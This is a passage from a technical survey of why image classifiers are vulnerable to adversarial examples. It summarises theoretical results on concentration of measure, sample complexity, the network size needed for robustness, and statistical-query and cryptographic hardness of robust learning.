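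Real networks have been getting closer to that figure. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists robust accuracies at 8/255 of 43.21% for a baseline network from 2020 and 70.69% for one from 2023. The best network in Bunzel's catalogue reaches 75.28%, which is still about 18 percentage points short. Its error rate on unaltered images is close to the 5% that Prescott and colleagues assumed, so concentration leaves most of that gap unexplained.

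### Do larger images make it worse?

Shafahi and colleagues proved that higher dimension alone does not make images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The best possible classifier for the enlarged digits can withstand changes exactly b times as large in ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ2 norm of each image is also b times as large. The number of dimensions grows, but U grows with it and cancels the effect.

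In experiments, the researchers nevertheless found ordinary networks much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. After adversarial training, the size of the change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image's width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to a lower U, because photographs vary in more ways than digits do. But they didn't measure U for either dataset, and photographs are also harder to classify.

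Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a more realistic test by shrinking large images instead of enlarging small ones. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures that the networks had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks at four image sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell as image size increased, by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for generated pictures.

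The number of pixels grew 39-fold over the same range. If U had stayed constant, as it must for the cube theorem's strongest predictions, the required ℓ2 length would have stayed roughly constant and the change per pixel value would have fallen about 39-fold. If the extra pixels had only repeated old ones, the change per pixel value needn't have fallen at all. The results lie between these two cases.

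But the theorem can't explain the trend, because U was far from constant. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class and found that its share of the space shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. For seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change reaches about 0.58 per pixel value, whereas actual attacks needed less than 0.001. The boxes may be too small, because each class had only 300 original seed pictures, which the researchers rotated, cropped and otherwise altered to make more. But the boxes would have to be too small by an enormous factor for the theorem to explain the trend. A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are packed into small parts of the space like this, but the classes must also be well separated, and nobody has a practical way to check that for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel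 and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the images or from the design of the networks.

### Errors under random noise

There is one setting in which researchers know the distribution exactly, because they create it themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added bell-curve noise to images and compared how often networks failed on the noisy versions with how near the closest adversarial example was. For a flat decision boundary, one number determines the other. If noise of standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

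d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. So even occasional errors under heavy noise imply an error very close to the clean image.

Real networks roughly followed this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one case, noise made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which accepted any wrong label, found an error only 0.024 away, so the boundary was not equally flat in every direction. Adversarially trained networks departed most from the formula, with errors further away than it predicts.

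Ford and colleagues then applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the noisy images. For any network, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error can't exceed the same −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The five networks they tested were already close to this limit, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise. A theorem that holds for every classifier therefore accounts for most of what the experiment found. But the theorem concerns noisy images rather than clean ones, and it takes the error rate in noise as given. A network that classified noisy images as well as people do would have a much higher limit.

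The obvious way to try this is to train on noisy images. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, such training made networks more accurate in noise and moved adversarial examples further away, though not as far as adversarial training did. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, it didn't move them further away.

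## Could a robust classifier exist but be out of reach of learning?

Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that much more robust image classifiers are geometrically possible. If so, training is failing to find them. The cause could be too few examples, too small a network, or a search that takes too long. Most proofs about these limits concern artificial tasks.

### How many examples robustness takes

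*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that takes one example to learn in the ordinary sense but many to learn robustly. The two classes are clouds of points in n dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector whose coordinates have a typical size of 1. Each coordinate of a point also has random noise of typical size around n^(1/4). In high dimensions, this noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but the signal adds up across all of them.

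Suppose the learner sees one point from the first class and uses its coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier gets at least 99% of new points right, but its weights are mostly noise. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can shift the classifier's total by about ε · n^(5/4), while the signal contributes only about n, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds roughly n^(−1/4). Averaging N examples divides the noise in the weights by √N. With N on the order of √n, the noise is no larger than the signal, and the classifier can withstand changes of a fixed size however large n is.

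No other method does much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about

ε² · √n / log n

examples, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy of about one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough to learn a robust classifier.

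There is no such shortcut for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it labelled nearly all its training images correctly under attack. It classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% under attack. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that the extra images don't have to be labelled. Part of robustness is giving an image and its altered versions the same label, and a network can be trained to do this without being given the correct label.

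Bubeck and colleagues argue that data are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose the learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. It tests every candidate on the training examples, under every allowed perturbation, and keeps the one that fails least often. A candidate that fails on more than 1% of inputs gets through N examples without a failure with probability below 0.99^N. If the list contains a perfect candidate and 2^1000 others, about 69,000 examples give the learner a two-in-three chance of eliminating every bad one. Doubling the length of the list adds only 69 examples. In general, if the best of M candidates fails at a rate δ, the learner can get within δ′ of that rate with a number of examples of the order of

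(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log M

The task with two clouds amounts to about 2^n candidates, so this method needs on the order of n examples.

Bubeck and colleagues extend the argument to data that a neural network could generate. The number of examples that suffices then grows roughly with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For ten million weights and ten layers, that product is 100 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is large enough, though the true requirement may be far lower.

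Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) independently sharpened the general result. Both measure a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible combination. In the worst case, ordinary learning takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. Both proved that robust learning takes no more than that, up to a constant factor, if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. Their methods train many classifiers robustly on random selections of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

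This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, because their task is far from the worst case. Linear classifiers in n dimensions have a VC dimension of about n, but a learner needs only one example to separate the two clouds ordinarily and about √n to separate them robustly. An easy task can therefore need many more examples when robustness is required, but still no more than the hardest tasks need.

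### How large a network it takes

A similar counting argument limits how small a robust network can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function with p adjustable parameters that fits N examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of distance, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, L must be at least of the order of

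√(N · n / p)

A function with about N parameters can fit N training examples, but a smooth fit, with a small Lipschitz constant L, takes about N · n parameters, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality. A smooth function then has nearly the same value at almost every input, so it is unlikely to fit random errors in the labels. The probability that a given function fits them is roughly exp(−N · n / L²), up to constants in the exponent. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit the errors only if p is at least about N · n / L².

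*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which also need on the order of N · n parameters to fit their training data and remain stable. The original proof assumes that the network's weights are not enormous. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition for a common type of two-layer network, which needs about one neuron per example. The condition is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke built some with unlimited weights that violate the law.

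The isoperimetric assumption is more doubtful for images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption but gets a weaker bound. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that bound grows as N^(1/n) for general bounded data, where N is the number of training examples and n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, N^(1/n) is about 1.004. In any case, engineers can build larger networks, though these can still be fragile.

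### Easy to learn, hard to learn robustly

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding a robust classifier may take too long. No computer could test 2^1000 candidates one by one, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that for some tasks, a broad family of learning algorithms has no practical alternative to such a search.

They used the statistical query model, in which an algorithm gets averages over the data rather than individual examples. The algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, accurate to within some tolerance τ. For example, the function might be 1 for images whose top-left pixel is brighter than mid-grey and 0 for the rest, so that its average is the share of such images in each class. If the true share is 0.43 and τ is 0.01, the answer can be anything from 0.42 to 0.44. Estimating an average this precisely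 takes roughly 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 here. The model covers most standard methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, because a gradient is an average over the data.

The theorem describes a family of tasks in n dimensions, with inputs of length about √n. For any fixed robustness M and any small positive number ρ, the tasks have three properties:

1. An algorithm can learn an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
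2. A classifier exists that is correct on nearly all inputs under every ℓ2 change up to M. With unlimited computation, on the order of n examples are enough to find one with 99% robust accuracy.
3. To reach 99% robust accuracy against changes even slightly larger than ρ, a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

The construction starts with two distributions of a single number x that share many moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) with a bell curve. In the simplest case, the first distribution produces −1 and 1 equally often. The second produces 0 two-thirds of the time, and √3 and −√3 one-sixth of the time each. Both have an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average cube of 0, like the bell curve, but the average fourth power is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Despite the matching moments,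 every value of one is at least 0.73 from every value of the other. The full construction uses more values, so that more moments match, and blurs each value slightly.

Bubeck and colleagues then choose k random directions in the n-dimensional space. Along each of these, inputs in one class follow the first distribution and inputs in the other follow the second. Along all remaining directions, both classes follow the bell curve. Anyone who knows the k directions can separate the classes robustly, because an attacker would have to move an input along most of them. Without that knowledge, both classes look like noise. Each query can reveal something about only a tiny fraction of the exponentially many possible sets of directions.

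At this point the task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy without an attacker by adding a coordinate that is 0 for one class and ρ for the other. An ordinary learner can read the label from this coordinate, but an attacker who can make changes larger than ρ can erase the difference between the classes in it.

This step also makes the task artificial. Photographs may well contain cues that are just as useful and fragile, but nobody has shown that the rest of the picture is as hard to learn from as the hidden directions. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is. The model also doesn't cover methods that compare single examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believe these methods would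 fail too, because distances to the two classes follow almost the same distribution, but they haven't proved it.

Montasser proved a different kind of hardness in 2026, for a learner that can repeatedly call an idealised form of adversarial training. Each call returns the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the examples the learner supplies. For some families with VC dimension v, the learner needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 calls, no matter how many examples it has. For v = 20, that is over two million calls, whereas three are enough for ordinary learning. These families are also artificial. For linear classifiers, a number of calls proportional to v is enough.

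### Hardness from cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness result to all polynomial-time algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task is to distinguish random bit strings from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The generator multiplies two large primes, repeatedly takes square roots modulo the product, and outputs whether each root is odd or even. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its outputs, but if the assumption holds, nobody else can do so in polynomial time. The outputs are so rare among all strings that a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. A robust classifier therefore exists, and it withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. As before, adding a coordinate that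 reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the primes help the classifier recognise an output only if it is intact. If an attacker has flipped some bits, the classifier must try undoing every possible combination of flips, because nobody knows an efficient shortcut. For ten flips in a string of 3,072 bits, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations.

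Their solution uses an error-correcting code, which can recover a message even if an eighth of the bits are wrong. In one class, each message is a random string followed by one bit, computed from the string by a function that uses a secret key. In the other class, that last bit is flipped. A classifier with the key decodes the message and checks the bit, while a learner without it can only guess. This version requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Degwekar and colleagues call this a minimal assumption in cryptography. Both papers also give tasks for which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run, a possibility missing from the original list of four causes.

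Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse: if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function. After an attacker alters examples from both classes, the robust classifier still separates the two resulting distributions, but no efficient algorithm can learn to tell them apart. An earlier theorem shows that any such pair of distributions can be used to build a one-way function. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if image classification could be used to build such cryptographic tools. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one also exists but hasn't been discovered yet.

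That optimism depends, as they acknowledge, on a strict definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attack must reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Adversarially trained image classifiers already do far better than guessing, so the converse would not apply if only their remaining errors were hard to remove.

### When hardness hinders the attacker

Attackers have limited computing time too. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a task in which adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who alters the input must forge a new signature, which is possible only with unlimited time.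 The input also includes the key for checking the signature, protected by an error-correcting code so that small changes can't replace it. In another version, the classifier must always give an answer, and it is almost always right against efficient attackers but no better than guessing against attackers with unlimited time.

Such protection isn't available for every kind of data. When an input's components are independent, concentration of measure implies that almost every input is close to an error, but not how to find that error. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a polynomial-time attack that finds these errors, but it requires an error rate well above 1/√n, where n is the number of components. For 3,072 components, 1/√n is about 2%.

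Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed most of this restriction. Their attack goes through the components in order. At each one, it estimates by sampling how likely the input is to become an error if the remaining components are random. It changes the component if that would multiply the chance by a large enough factor, or if leaving it alone would reduce the chance by as much. For an error rate μ and a failure rate δ, the number of changes is at most of the order of

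√(n · ln(1/(μδ)))

which matches the best possible bound up to a constant factor. The signed inputs of Garg and colleagues escape this attack because each signature depends on the rest of the input, so the components aren't independent.

The attack's guarantee doesn't cover photographs either, for the same reason. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect image classifiers. Hardness currently offers ordinary networks little protection, since attackers routinely find adversarial examples by following the gradient.
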